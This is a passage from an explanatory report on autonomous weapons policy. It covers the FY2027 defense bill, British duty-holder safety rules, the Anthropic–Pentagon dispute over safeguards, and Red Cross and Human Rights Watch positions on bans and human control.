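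The House committee's version was looser and left more to the Pentagon. The committee released the final bill on 8 December, according to Marcia Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The research and testing part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on autonomy in uncrewed ships but none with general rules for autonomous weapons. If the Senate's rules survived, they are in another part of the bill.

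### The British approach

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy since November 2024 has called for "appropriate human oversight" of military AI, while the wider framework refers to "meaningful human control". Neither phrase is more precise than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

After a fire destroyed a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed 14 people, the British government reorganised its military flying safety system around "duty holders". These named senior officers are personally accountable for risks to life from the aircraft they operate, including risks to people on the ground. A duty holder must show that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means that reducing it further would take expense and effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

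Under that rule, a jet with a tolerable risk would still need a cheap extra relay if the relay made an accidental release much rarer. The American standard also calls for designers to reduce risk, and to prefer removing a hazard to posting a warning about it. But once a risk falls into a lower band, the American grades give a manager little reason to reduce it further.

### Speed, proof or prohibition

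People who want faster fielding argue that delay also harms people. An air force without enough drones may lose pilots or fail to stop missiles aimed at a city. The White House memorandum adds that precise weapons can reduce harm to civilians and that rivals are fielding theirs with little oversight. The Pentagon is acting on this view. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants the new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary laws, the command's organisers expect the defense secretary to delegate existing powers.

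This is a good argument for buying aircraft quickly and cutting paperwork that finds no faults, but a weaker one for shortening tests. A deadline can't produce evidence about rare failures, and an air force that fields 500 jets early exposes more people to any fault it has missed.

Others accept autonomous weapons in principle but want proof of reliability first. The AI company Anthropic took this position in its dispute with the Pentagon. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

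The Pentagon's position is that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how force is used because they answer for it, and that a supplier able to withdraw a tool in wartime has a kind of veto over them. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. Anthropic argues that the people who built a model may understand its failures better than the buyer does. Both concerns could be met if the government itself demanded evidence about those failures, as the Senate bill partly would. The two sides would still need to agree on how reliable a system must be, and the current directive gives no figure.

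The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2021 that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It wants other autonomous weapons used only where civilians are absent and a human can intervene, with limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the American directive on autonomous weapons an inadequate response to their ethical, legal and security risks.

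The argument from unpredictability is strong for learned components, because nobody can list in advance the errors they will make on unfamiliar scenes. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit cannot judge whether an attack is lawful. Opponents reply that every weapon is unpredictable to some degree, and that a simple monitor can confine an unpredictable program to a predictable area. Such a monitor can limit where a weapon lands, but it cannot ensure that the target inside that area is the right one. Many accidents could also still happen under a ban, since the pilots at Pocheon were aboard their aircraft and a weapon rack can fail on any jet.

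The Red Cross's limits on time and area closely resemble those in the Pentagon's safety guide. The main difference is that the Red Cross wants them in a binding treaty. A growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Government experts have discussed the subject at the United Nations for about a decade, and the UN had aimed for a treaty by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security reported only modest progress, partly because governments still disagreed about which weapons the treaty would cover.
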